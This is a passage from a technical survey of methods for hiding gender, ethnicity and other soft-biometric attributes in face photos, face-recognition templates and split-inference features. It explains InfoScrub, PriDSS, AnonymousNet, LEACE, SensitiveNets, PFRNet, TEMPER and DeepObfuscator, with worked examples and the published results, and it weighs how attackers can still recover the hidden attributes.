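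Some schemes let the owner undo the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods for covering only a few soft biometrics and for altering photos permanently. Their reversible attribute privacy preservation (RAPP) scheme handles many face attributes and can restore the original. Fang, Jin and colleagues present another reversible scheme in *Nagisa*. They object that earlier tools don't let users choose the new value of an attribute that has several, such as brown rather than grey for someone hiding blond hair.

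Reversible editing suits a photo archive whose owner needs the originals but may not trust whoever stores the files. Anyone who can restore a photo can also read its attributes, so the protection depends on keeping the means of restoration from attackers.

### InfoScrub

An attacker who knows that a tool flips an attribute can recover the true value by reversing the classifier's answer, as with the photos that Chhabra's team perturbed. In *InfoScrub*, Wang, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) therefore aim for a face that leaves a classifier undecided. Their method inverts the attribute, then searches for the most ambiguous mixture of the original and inverted photos.

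To invert an attribute such as blond hair, the software uses an encoder to split the photo into general visual features and a short code with one entry for each attribute. It then changes the entry for that attribute, and a decoder computes what to add to the original pixels so that the face matches the new code.

Earlier attribute editors often learned to remove only enough of an attribute to satisfy the training classifier, for example by erasing just the bridge of a pair of glasses. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with two, one for edits that remove an attribute and one for edits that add it, and kept updating both on the generator's own images. Each classifier's boundary ends up closer to real examples of the target, so partial edits no longer pass.

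For the mixture, another network chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x̄

x is the original photo and x̄ the inverted one. If a hair pixel has a brightness of 200 in the blond original and 60 in the dark-haired version, a weight of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 116. Training pushes both classifiers towards a probability of 50%, while a discriminator keeps the result realistic. In the team's examples, the network blended blond hair into black and put light make-up on a man's face. It located the relevant regions even though the training labels applied only to whole images.

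The team measured uncertainty as entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the classifier gives the attribute a 50% probability and 0 when it is certain. The attacker was a ResNet-18 network that the team had trained separately on about 150,000 CelebA photos. An ordinary classifier is nearly always certain of its answer, so for this measurement they retrained the network on blends of two photos with blended labels, which makes its probabilities less extreme. Over ten attributes, its average entropy rose from 0.2 bits, about that of a classifier that is 97% sure, to 0.81 bits, about that of one that is 75% sure.

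The table gives results for six of the attributes. The first column of figures shows how often the attacker, before retraining, still identified the attribute correctly after an inversion with no mixing.

| CelebA label | Correct after inversion | Entropy for "yes" faces, before and after mixing | Entropy for "no" faces, before and after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.7% | 0.12 → 0.84 | 0.23 → 0.86 |
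| Eyeglasses | 3.6% | 0.59 → 0.82 | 0.04 → 0.89 |
| Blond hair | 10.2% | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.83 |
| Wavy hair | 28.6% | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.72 |
| No beard | 13.1% | 0.13 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Young | 29.7% | 0.24 → 0.79 | 0.46 → 0.64 |

After a plain inversion, the attacker was right about "male" only 3.7% of the time, so anyone who knew about the tool could reverse every answer and be right 96.3% of the time. An ambiguous photo prevents this because an undecided answer can't be reversed. Inversion still does more damage to an unsuspecting collector, because it puts a wrong entry in the database, while an ambiguous photo does so only about half the time.

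The team found that "no" faces usually became more ambiguous than "yes" faces, and concluded that adding a feature to a photo is easier than removing one. This explanation also fits two exceptions, "no beard" and "young", where the "yes" face is the plainer one. Making a clean-shaven face ambiguous means adding stubble, and making a young face ambiguous means adding wrinkles.

The mixed photos still reveal some information about the original attributes. On average, the ResNet-18 attacker gave men a 62.0% probability of being male and women 38.8%. For wavy hair, the averages were 80.0% for people who had it and 38.1% for people who didn't. All eight attributes with published averages stayed on the correct side of 50%, so an attacker could exploit this without retraining by choosing the more likely answer. The ResNet-18 had never trained on InfoScrub's mixtures, and a network that had might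 separate the two groups better.

Editing one attribute also changes others. When the team relaxed the penalty for altering untargeted attributes, the attacker's accuracy on the targeted attribute fell from 15.5% to 13.0%, but its accuracy on the others fell from 86.3% to 78.1%. They did not test whether a face matcher could still recognise the person.

### Borrowing parts of another face

Rot, Križaj and colleagues present PriDSS, a method that combines two faces, in *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments*. They keep the eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background of the original because they assume the facial parts carry most of the identity. The rest, which they call global context, includes the smoothness of the skin and any beard, and comes from an artificial face of the opposite gender. StyleGAN2, a pretrained face generator, merges the two.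 Because PriDSS keeps the original hair and nose, it does not hide them.

The software tries several artificial faces and keeps the best result, which is the one with the lowest value of

|2P(male) − 1| − similarity

The score is a gender classifier's certainty, from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain), minus the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the result, and the lowest score wins. In one example, merging a woman's face with three different male faces gave similarities of 0.711, 0.707 and 0.682, and probabilities of "male" of 0.596, 0.546 and 0.490. The scores are −0.519, −0.615 and −0.662, so the third face is chosen. The merged result resembles her least, but the loss in similarity is small compared with the gain in ambiguity.

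The team tested PriDSS on 2,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, half of them female. They measured gender recognition by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured realism by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

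| Measure | Original faces | PrivacyNet | PriDSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender AUC | 0.981 | 0.540 | 0.590 |
| Equal error rate, original against altered face | – | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FID | – | 57.5 | 25.4 |

Compared with PrivacyNet, PriDSS more than halved the FID, but its equal error rate was about ten times higher. That error rate comes from a lenient test, since each same-person pair was a face and its own altered copy, which share pose, lighting and hairstyle. Three of the recovery attacks in PrivacyProber raised PriDSS's gender AUC to 0.603 at most. The PriDSS team describes the results as ambiguous to people as well as machines, but its only evidence is example pictures and classifier scores.

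The experiment didn't swap the segments one at a time, so it can't show whether the skin, the beard or something else carries most of the gender signal. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2024), Peter Rot said that hiding gender means modifying many regions of the face, and that changing every cue can leave an image with no identity information.

*Daljinska avtentikacija obrazov z interpretabilno zaščito zasebnosti spola in izvorne identitete* (Rot, 2026) describes a way to hide the gender and identity of people who log in with their faces. The user's phone merges each photo with a fixed "key", a face of the opposite gender that looks unlike the user. The eyes, skin and hair come from the key. The phone checks that the merged face no longer matches the original and that a gender classifier gives no clear result, and tries another key if either check fails. The server receives only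 merged faces and compares them with one another.

On real CelebA photos, the AUC for gender classification fell from 0.996 to 0.564 with FairFace, the classifier used on the phone, and from 0.999 to 0.625 with one the phone had not used. Matching an original photo to its merged version was barely better than guessing (AUC 0.544), while merged photos of the same person matched each other almost as well as unedited ones did. Preventing matches to the originals addresses a weakness of PrivacyNet and PriDSS, whose outputs still match the person's other photos, so an attacker who finds an unedited photo can tell the person's gender from it.

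Rot's matching results are good, but for same-person pairs he used only photos that had passed the phone's checks at the first attempt. Two merged photos of one person also share the key's eyes, skin and hair, so some of their similarity comes from the key. Rot allows different users to share a key, because the server compares each login with only one account. He does not separately report how often the server would accept a stranger who uses the account holder's key, which a thief might try to obtain.

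The paper also reports that PrivacyNet's photos hardly match their originals, with an AUC of 0.564. This contradicts both the PrivacyNet paper and the PriDSS experiment, where the equal error rate was 0.7%. Rot reimplemented PrivacyNet from its description because the code was not public, so the low AUC probably reflects the reimplementation more than the original model.

### Sharing a combination of attributes

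In *AnonymousNet*, Li and Lin (2019) choose a face's new attributes based on the other faces in the collection. Their software predicts 40 attributes for each face and selects which to change. A version of StarGAN, an image generator that edits faces according to labels, then redraws the face, and finally the software adds a small perturbation.

The choice of attributes draws on k-anonymity, which here means that at least k people share each combination of attributes. Suppose a collection contains six portraits, including one of a woman with blond hair and glasses.

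| Portrait | Original labels | Released labels |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Blond, pointy nose, glasses | Blond, pointy nose, no glasses |
| Person 2 | Blond, pointy nose, no glasses | Unchanged |
| Person 3 | Blond, pointy nose, no glasses | Unchanged |
| Person 4 | Brown, rounded nose, no glasses | Unchanged |
| Person 5 | Brown, rounded nose, no glasses | Unchanged |
| Person 6 | Brown, pointy nose, no glasses | Brown, rounded nose, no glasses |

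Originally, the woman and person 6 each have a combination of attributes that nobody else has, so k is 1. Removing her glasses and rounding person 6's nose produces two groups of three, which raises k to 3. An attacker who knows only her released labels then has a one in three chance of picking her portrait.

That limit holds only for attackers who see only the labels. An attacker with another photo of the woman can compute its embedding and compare it with those of all six pictures in the collection. Her portrait might score 0.70 and the other five less than 0.15, because removing her glasses hardly affects the features a recognition network uses to identify her. The attacker would then find her, although k is still 3. A larger k wouldn't help, because blond women with pointy noses still have different faces.

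For a picture to be k-anonymous, k people must share it. The older k-Same algorithm replaces each face with an average of k faces, so even a perfect matcher can't pick the right person more than one time in k, but nobody in the group has a portrait of their own. AnonymousNet keeps individual portraits, but in a test by Wen's team, Azure Face could still match most of them to the originals.

Li and Lin also discuss l-diversity and t-closeness, which protect a sensitive attribute inside a group. If the woman's group of three contained only women, an attacker who could not tell which portrait was hers would still know her gender. Entropy l-diversity requires the attribute's entropy within each group to be at least log₂ l bits. A group of two women and one man has an entropy of 0.92 bits, just short of the 1 bit required for l = 2.

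Under t-closeness, an attribute's distribution within a group must be close to its distribution in the whole collection. AnonymousNet checks this for each label, keeping the label if the gap is no more than a threshold t and reversing it otherwise. It then makes some random changes to make the outcome harder to predict.

The calculation also assumes that the generator changes the attributes a classifier detects. In InfoScrub's tests of ordinary StarGAN, the attacker still identified the original value of "male" in 39.3% of edited photos and of "heavy makeup" in 69.8%. If AnonymousNet's version fails similarly, some portraits in a supposed group of three would still show their original attributes.

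Li and Lin evaluated AnonymousNet with example pictures and image-quality scores but ran no face-matching test. They observed that age and gender do more to distinguish people than cheekbone height, but k-anonymity gives every label the same weight.

### Looking less like oneself

Redrawing tends to work better than perturbation on classifiers the designer has never seen. When Yang and colleagues tried commercial face services, as described earlier, a face-editing method hid the most, but their volunteers mostly found such images unsuitable for social media. Redrawing transfers better because any classifier can detect a beard or darker hair, but the volunteers objected because everyone the user knows would see the change too.

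FID measures how closely images resemble real photos in general, so a flawless portrait of a stranger can score well. InfoScrub's FID of 9.5, compared with 12.5 for StarGAN, therefore doesn't show whether friends would recognise the person in an edited portrait. A face matcher's score is more relevant but still not enough, because a matcher can accept a face that people think has changed a great deal, as Wen's team found with AnonymousNet. A direct test would be to show the edited portraits to people who know the person. The PrivacyNet, InfoScrub and PriDSS teams didn't do this.

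Unlike a perturbation, a generator can hide an attribute from people as well as from software, which some users want. For example, a woman with a stalker could use one to make her blond hair brown in her photos. She would have to make the same edit in every photo she posts, since one picture with blond hair would reveal that the others were edited.

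## Face templates with attributes removed

Nobody looks at a stored template, so the operator of a recognition system can change it much more freely than a generator can change a portrait. The operator uses a collection of faces to learn a transform, a fixed calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, and applies it to every embedding at enrolment and at each later login.

Two templates of the same person must still match after the transform. Most systems compare templates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If two photos of the same woman score 0.7 and photos of two different people score about 0, the transform should keep most of that gap. It should also leave her template no closer to those of other women than to those of men. No transform can do both perfectly for a fixed attribute such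 as gender, so the methods differ in how much recognition accuracy they give up.

### Deleting numbers from the embedding

Incremental variable elimination (IVE), which Philipp Terhörst's group published in 2019, deletes the numbers in a face embedding that help most in predicting an attribute. The software trains a set of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on individual numbers, to predict gender from the embedding. It then deletes the few numbers that matter most to the trees' predictions, and repeats. *Distill and De-bias* (2021) used IVE to reduce bias in face verification, cutting 512 numbers to 412. *Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* tested IVE as a rival method and deleted 300 of the 512 numbers, five at a time.

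Morales and colleagues found that gender information is spread across the embedding. IVE therefore has to delete many of the embedding's numbers, and each deletion also removes some information about identity.

Multi-IVE extends the method to several attributes at once. As Rot, Terhörst and colleagues describe in *ASPECD*, the software first uses principal component analysis (PCA), or a related technique, to convert each template into uncorrelated components. It scores the components for all the chosen attributes, sets those that reveal the most about them to zero and converts the result back, so the template keeps its original length. One variant always keeps the five components with the most variation.

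Multi-IVE's developers also ran a control that other studies left out, deleting numbers from the embedding in random order. According to Öztürk and colleagues, this removed as much attribute information as choosing the numbers by score. Some of the apparent success of deletion therefore comes from making the template shorter.

### Erasing a direction

A combination of numbers in a face template can predict gender even when no single number is enough. The weights of a linear classifier trained to predict gender define a direction, and a template's score is its position along that direction. Removing the direction sets every template's score to zero and doesn't change anything at right angles to it.

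Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and a classifier computes a score by multiplying them by the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results. It labels a face "woman" if the score is positive. To erase the direction given by these weights, the software multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by each person's score and subtracts the result from their embedding. Anna's embedding is (2, 11), so her score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10, and the software subtracts (6, 8).

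| Person | Gender | Embedding | Gender score | Embedding after erasure | Distance from (0, 0) after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Woman | (2, 11) | 10 | (−4, 3) | 5 |
| Beth | Woman | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) | 5 |
| Carl | Man | (−18, 1) | −10 | (−12, 9) | 15 |
| David | Man | (6, −17) | −10 | (12, −9) | 15 |

All four people still have different templates, but Anna's and Carl's are now 10 apart instead of about 22, so the system is more likely to confuse them. The average template is (0, 0) for both the women and the men. However, a circle of radius 10 around that point separates the two women inside it from the two men outside. A classifier with a curved boundary, such as a small neural network, can learn that boundary and identify everyone's gender correctly.

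In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeat this kind of erasure in a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, erase the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on what remains, continuing until no linear classifier does better than guessing. One round is often not enough, because the direction a classifier uses may differ from the line joining the two groups' averages. Suppose each template has two numbers and the groups' averages differ in both. If the classifier relies only on the first number, erasing its direction leaves the difference in the second.

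INLP was developed for word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, and tested on words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. A small neural network trained on the resulting embeddings still reached 85.0%.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removes the difference between the groups' averages, guarded against linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds and disturbed the remaining information less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why with a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same average template. With any of the usual (convex) losses, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as if each template were replaced by its group's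 average. If the averages are equal, the replaced templates are all identical, so the classifier can do no better than giving everyone the same answer.

The method in that paper, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes only that part. For an attribute with two values, P covers at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, so LEACE barely changes a 512-number embedding. The software computes the formula directly from the data, without repeated training.

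In the four-person example, LEACE would give the same templates as the table, and the circle would still work. The guarantee about linear classifiers covers the average loss that training minimises, not accuracy, so a straight line can still classify three of the four people correctly by separating Carl from the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings by a linear score. On real face templates, Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE stopped a linear attacker but not a neural network.

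### Training against a classifier

SensitiveNets, a method by Morales and colleagues, trains a few extra layers on top of a frozen recognition network. Its loss has one part for preserving identity and another for removing gender and ethnicity.

The identity part is a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of two photos of one person, A and P, and a photo N of somebody else, and the loss is

‖φ(A) − φ(P)‖² − ‖φ(A) − φ(N)‖² + 0.2

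where φ is the new template. If the squared distance is 0.9 between the two photos of one person and 1.0 between the photos of different people, the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training lowers it by pulling A and P together and pushing N away. The team used about 100,000 difficult triplets, in which the stranger's photo was less than 0.2 further away than the matching one, or even closer.

The attribute part uses a detector that predicts gender or ethnicity from the template. For each photo, the loss adds

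log(1 + |0.9 − p|)

where p is the probability that the detector gives to one fixed answer, such as "male", whoever is in the photo. A woman's template with p = 0.02 adds about 0.63, and a man's with p = 0.98 adds about 0.08. The cheapest solution is a template that makes the detector 90% sure of "male" for everyone.

A template could fool one detector and still reveal gender in some other way. The team therefore trains the layers one at a time and retrains the detector after each, so that the next layer can remove whatever the new detector finds. At least three layers were necessary. The method's two parts can use separate photo collections, which helps because photos labelled by identity are much more common than photos labelled by ethnicity.

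The team also compared SensitiveNets with the semi-adversarial network of Mirjalili and colleagues. They trained new gender classifiers on embeddings of CelebA photos altered by that network, a test Mirjalili's team had not reported. The best classifier was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the original photos. With SensitiveNets, the best of three classifiers was 67.3% accurate.

### Splitting identity from attributes

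PFRNet, introduced in *Learning privacy enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, puts gender information in a separate part of the representation, whereas *SensitiveNets* has no separate place for it. Researchers call this a decoupled, or disentangled, representation. One encoder turns the 512-number embedding into 496 numbers for identity, and a second encoder turns it into 16 numbers for gender. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original embedding from both, which helps limit the information lost in encoding. The operator stores only the 496 identity numbers.

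To keep gender out of the identity part, the team compares the men's and women's distributions through their moments. The first moment of a number is its average, and the second is the average of its square. The loss is the gap between the two groups' moments, for the first and second moment of every number. A further loss pushes the groups apart in the gender part:

exp(−d²)

Here d is the difference between the men's and women's moments. The loss is 1 when d is 0 and about 0.02 when d is 2.

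Matching second moments solves the problem of the circle in the earlier example. After erasure, the squares of the women's numbers average 16 and 9, and those of the men's average 144 and 81, so PFRNet's loss would be high even though the averages of the numbers themselves are equal. But the method compares each number separately, so it can miss a pattern between numbers. If two women have the templates (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), every moment of each number is the same for both groups. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for the women and −1 for the men, which identifies everyone's gender.

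The 16 numbers reserved for gender also contained some identity information. On CelebA, matching people by these numbers gave an equal error rate of 23.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

ASPECD extends PFRNet's approach to attributes with more than two values and lets users choose one or more attributes to hide. It chains modules that each work like PFRNet on one attribute. For ethnicity, the loss compares the moments of every pair of groups. Each module replaces the attribute part of the embedding with its average over the training data, and the decoder turns both parts back into a full embedding. A template passes through one module to hide ethnicity and through a second to hide gender as well. Because every output has the same format as an ordinary embedding, the system can still compare templates from people who made different choices.

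Rot and colleagues found that the order of the modules strongly affects both attribute suppression and recognition errors. In templates from five recognition models, whichever attribute came first was suppressed more than the second. With the CosFace model, putting ethnicity first raised the false non-match rate from 1.1% to 2.7% at a false match rate of 1%, while putting gender first raised it about fifteenfold. The team attributes this to some orders making it harder to separate identity from attributes.

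They also tuned Multi-IVE to hide gender to the same degree as ASPECD, then compared the two methods' other results. ASPECD rejected fewer genuine pairs on four of the five models. On the fifth, CosFace, it rejected more but hid ethnicity better.

### Changing how the system compares templates

Some methods make a template hard for a classifier to interpret without identifying which information in it concerns gender, so they need no attribute labels. Systems that use these methods need a special way to compare templates.

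PE-MIU splits the embedding into blocks, called minimum information units, and stores them in random order. A 512-number embedding split into blocks of 16 numbers has 32 blocks. At login, the software realigns the blocks of the two templates before comparing them. Shuffling disrupts gender classifiers because they rely on each position meaning the same thing in every template. The blocks still contain the information, so the protection fails if attackers put them back in order.

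Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, store what a face is not. Their method has three steps at enrolment:

1. A network enlarges a 128-number FaceNet embedding to 4,096 numbers.
2. The software sorts each number into one of three or four bins, such as low, medium and high, with about the same number of training faces in each.
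3. It replaces each bin with a different one chosen at random. If the woman's 40th number is "high", the database might record "low" or "medium", but never "high".

At login, the software runs only the first two steps and measures the share of positions where the new template *differs* from the stored one. For two photos of the same person, that share should be close to 1. Suppose the photos fall into the same bin at 90% of positions. With three bins, the new template differs from the stored one at all of those positions and at about half of the others, which gives a score of 0.95. Two strangers who agree at only a third of positions score about 0.67. Random replacement adds noise to these scores, but the enlargement makes the noise small compared with the gap between the two scores.

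With three bins, every stored value rules out one possibility and leaves two. Each value gives little information about its position, but 4,096 of them together can allow a good guess about gender. The team also warns about attackers who obtain several stored templates made from the same original. With three bins, two such templates rule out different bins at about half the positions, which reveals those positions exactly. The team recommends training a separate enlargement network for each database.

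### The developers' own results

The table gives the gender results that each method's developers reported. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues collected the results for IVE and PE-MIU in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021). ColorFeret contains photos taken in controlled conditions.

| Method | Test photos | Gender prediction, before and after | Recognition, before and after |
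|---|---|---|---|
| IVE | ColorFeret | 94.8% → 77.9% correct | Equal error rate 3.1% → 3.8% |
| SensitiveNets | DiveFace for gender, LFW for recognition | 97.7% → 58.8% correct | Verification accuracy 98.4% → 95.8% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | 1.8% → 43.5% wrong | Equal error rate 5.9% → 8.6% |
| ASPECD, ethnicity module first | Part of VGGFace2, CosFace model | AUC 0.991 → 0.895 | Equal error rate 1.0% → 2.0% |
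| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | 97.6% → 51.9% correct | Equal error rate 2.15% → 3.11% |
| Negative face recognition, three bins | ColorFeret | 97.3% → about 92% correct | Equal error rate 1.97% → 3.18% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different photos, recognition models and classifiers. PFRNet's gender result comes from logistic regression, a linear classifier. This was an easy test, because PFRNet's training makes the average templates for men and women equal, which is enough to defeat a linear classifier. In the PFRNet team's experiments on CelebA, matching the averages alone gave almost the same result as the full method. Rot and colleagues later tested PFRNet on their five recognition models and took the best of three classifiers. In those tests, PFRNet closed 4% to 47% of the gap between the original gender AUC and guessing.

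Terhörst's team emphasised how much negative face recognition reduced the accuracy of each of four classifiers. On ColorFeret, the reduction was 22.2% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) but only 4.5% for a support vector machine, which had started at 96.6%. An attacker would use the support vector machine, so the table gives its accuracy after negative face recognition is applied.

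All these teams trained new but ordinary classifiers on protected templates. Osorio-Roig and colleagues observe that earlier work generally did not test attacks designed for the protection method being tested. PE-MIU is a partial exception, since its developers proposed an attack that accounts for the shuffling. Osorio-Roig's team designed its own attack, which finds the most similar templates in a labelled collection, and used it successfully against both PFRNet and PE-MIU.

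### TEMPER

TEMPER, by Öztürk and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, which gives a shorter vector of k numbers, then scales that vector to unit length. The team tried values of k from 12 to 256. The hard part is choosing the weights.

The weights start from PCA, which keeps only the k directions in which a sample of 500,000 embeddings varies most. PCA needs no attribute labels, and the shortened templates are already enough to tell people apart. It also removes much of the gender information. With k = 22, the strongest attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 96.0% to 58.4% before any training against a classifier.

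Training then removes more of the attribute information. A classifier is trained to predict the attribute from the template, while the transform is trained to maximize the classifier's entropy, the measure of uncertainty that InfoScrub uses for photos. SensitiveNets instead pushes its detector towards one confident answer. With the best possible classifier, maximum entropy would mean that the template contained no information about the attribute. A real classifier only approximates this, so the team bases its conclusions on attackers trained afterwards.

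The transform has at least two ways to make the classifier fail without removing the attributes. One is to squeeze all the templates into a tiny region, where the classifier would struggle to tell them apart. The software rescales the templates before the classifier receives them, so squeezing has no effect.

The transform could also give everyone the same template, which reveals neither gender nor identity. A relational term discourages that by adding, for each pair of photos of the same person,

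(r₁ · r₂ − x₁ · x₂)²

where x₁ · x₂ is the similarity of the two embeddings and r₁ · r₂ that of the two templates. If the embeddings of two photos have a similarity of 0.8, identical templates would have a similarity of 1 and add a penalty of 0.04. The term is zero only if the transform leaves the similarity at 0.8.

Two other parts of the method have smaller effects. A decoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from the template and a separate 32-number code for the attribute, much as in PFRNet. The classifier also trains on templates saved from earlier steps, so that the transform cannot hide gender by moving it back to where an earlier classifier would have found it.

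The team tested the parts of the method by leaving them out. The results are for gender with k = 42, and the entropy term has a weight of 30 in the trained versions. The team measured the true match rate at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Version | True match rate | Strongest attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| PCA only, no training | 92.0% | 70.7% |
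| Complete TEMPER | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| Random starting weights instead of PCA | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| No decoder or saved templates | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| No decoder, saved templates or relational term | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| No saved templates or relational term, random starting weights | 1.7% | 71.8% |

Without the PCA start, TEMPER recognised people just as well but hid gender much less. Removing the relational term lowered recognition by about 13 percentage points. When the hidden attribute was ethnicity, recognition fell much further, from 83.9% to 41.0%, in a version without the decoder and saved templates. Without both the relational term and the PCA start, recognition collapsed and gender was still readable. A nonlinear transform was worse than the linear one at both recognising people and hiding gender.

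The operator can adjust the balance between privacy and matching accuracy by changing the weight of the entropy term. With a template length of k = 42, raising the weight from 3 to 100 lowered the true match rate from 92.1% to 70.8%, but the attacker's accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 52.0%. A low weight therefore provides most of the privacy with little loss of matching accuracy. Template length matters more. With k = 256, the attacker still reached at least 95.5% at every weight, presumably because a long template can encode gender in many places.

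Hiding gender also made false match rates more equal between women and men. Before the transform, women's rate was 1.35 times the average of the two groups, and men's was 0.74 times. At one of TEMPER's less strict settings, the figures were 1.04 and 0.96. But the transform also made the system wrongly reject more people of both genders, and it still rejected women more often, at 7.8% against 4.5% for men.

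TEMPER removes one attribute at a time, and it hides ethnicity less reliably than gender. In the main test, the attackers learned from VGGFace2, which the team had also used to train the transform. The best setting that kept the attackers' accuracy for ethnicity close to chance had a true match rate of 79.6%. The team then gave the attackers photos of half the people in each test collection to learn from and tested them on the other half. One setting still hid gender, but at every ethnicity setting the team tried, the attackers' accuracy exceeded the 27.5% counted as close to chance. At a setting that favours recognition, their accuracy for ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

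## Filtering features on the user's device

Template methods usually start from an unaltered photo, but for some services the photo can stay on the phone. Suppose an app sorts the woman's portraits by whether she is smiling. The developer trains a network to detect smiles and splits it in two. The phone runs the first layers and sends their output, the features, to the developer's server, which runs the rest. Researchers call this split inference or collaborative inference.

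The phone could also run the whole network and send only the word "smiling". Osia, Taheri and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Private-Feature Extraction*, argue against this because the network may be too large for the phone and the company may not want to give away its whole model. Their timings weaken the point about size, at least for small networks. On an Android phone, stopping at the deepest cut they tested took 91% longer than stopping at the shallowest, and running the whole network took 122% longer. Running the whole network therefore took only about 16% longer than stopping at the deepest cut.

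### What the features still reveal

Splitting a network between a phone and a server does not by itself remove information from the features the phone sends. Phones often run only a few layers, and *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) points out that features from such shallow networks retain a great deal of information about the input. An attacker who has photos and their features can train a network to reconstruct photos from features. With a copy of the phone's layers, the attacker can also adjust an image until those layers produce the features the phone sent.

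In *Facial Data Minimization*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried both attacks on the first five layers of a face recognition network. They compared each rebuilt photo with the original by structural similarity, which gives identical images a score of 1. On LFW, photos rebuilt by the trained network scored 0.99, and those made by adjusting an image scored 0.62. Osia's team rebuilt recognisable faces even from a late layer of a network that predicted only attributes. The attacks have since improved. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes one, based on a generative adversarial network, that also worked against defences and in black-box settings.

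Inferring an attribute from the features is easier than reconstructing the photo. The attacker sends labelled photos through the app, collects the resulting features and trains a classifier on them. In *DeepObfuscator* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2019), such a classifier identified gender correctly in 97.36% of CelebA photos when the features were unfiltered.

### How DeepObfuscator trains the phone's layers

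Li's team tried to train the layers that run on the phone to discard private information while keeping what the server needs. They split VGG16, a standard image classifier, after its first four convolutional layers. The output is 304,128 numbers, more than twice the number of pixel values in the photo, so the features can retain everything in the photo unless training removes some of it.

DeepObfuscator uses four networks. The encoder runs on the phone, and the task classifier runs on the server and detects smiles. The other two simulate an attacker during training. The training classifier predicts the private attribute, such as gender, and the reconstruction network rebuilds the photo by reversing the encoder layer by layer.

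The encoder's training alternates between two losses:

L_task + λ₂ [S(photo, rebuilt) − S(noise, rebuilt)]

L_task − λ₁ L_private

L_task and L_private are the cross-entropy losses of the task classifier and the training classifier. S is multi-scale structural similarity, which compares two images at several levels of detail and runs from 0 to 1. The λ values are weights. In combination, the encoder minimises

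L_task − λ₁ L_private + λ₂ [S(photo, rebuilt) − S(noise, rebuilt)]

The encoder has to help the task classifier, hinder the training classifier and make every rebuilt photo look like random noise. An earlier method, PAN, used a loss that only increased the pixel differences between the rebuilt photo and the original. When Li's team used that loss instead, many pixels around the face changed, but the person was still easy to identify.

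The team first trains the encoder and task classifier together without any protection, then gives the two attacking networks a head start. After that, training repeats a cycle of four batches of photos:

1. The encoder learns to defeat the reconstruction network.
2. The encoder learns to defeat the training classifier.
3. Both attacking networks learn from the encoder's new features.
4. The task classifier adapts to the new features, which restores its accuracy.

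The order matters because the two protections interfere with each other. When the team trained the encoder fully against one attack and then the other, the later training undid the earlier protection.

### What DeepObfuscator hid

With smiling as the allowed task and gender as the private attribute, the similarity between original and rebuilt photos fell from 0.9458 to 0.3175. Three other reconstruction networks, trained afterwards, did no better. Forty volunteers tried to match rebuilt faces to one of four originals and were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The training classifier's accuracy for gender fell to 58.85%, while accuracy on the allowed task fell by about 2%. The encoder took about a tenth of a second per photo on a Google Pixel phone.

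Li's team also showed that preventing image reconstruction does not prevent attribute recognition, or vice versa. When they trained only against reconstruction, the rebuilt images looked meaningless to people, but a classifier still identified gender correctly in 93.7% of them. When they trained only against the gender classifier, the rebuilt images still showed who the person was. An attribute such as gender can be a single bit of information, so it can survive in a badly degraded image, and removing it leaves most of the face intact.

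The gender result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the training classifier and not from an attacker trained after the defence was final. CelebA contains more women than men, and *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives 57.43% as the score for guessing gender on it. With λ₁ raised to 10, DeepObfuscator's training classifier scored 55.85%, probably worse than giving everyone the same answer. A score that low suggests that the classifier failed to adapt to the encoder's changes, so it doesn't show that the features contain no gender information.

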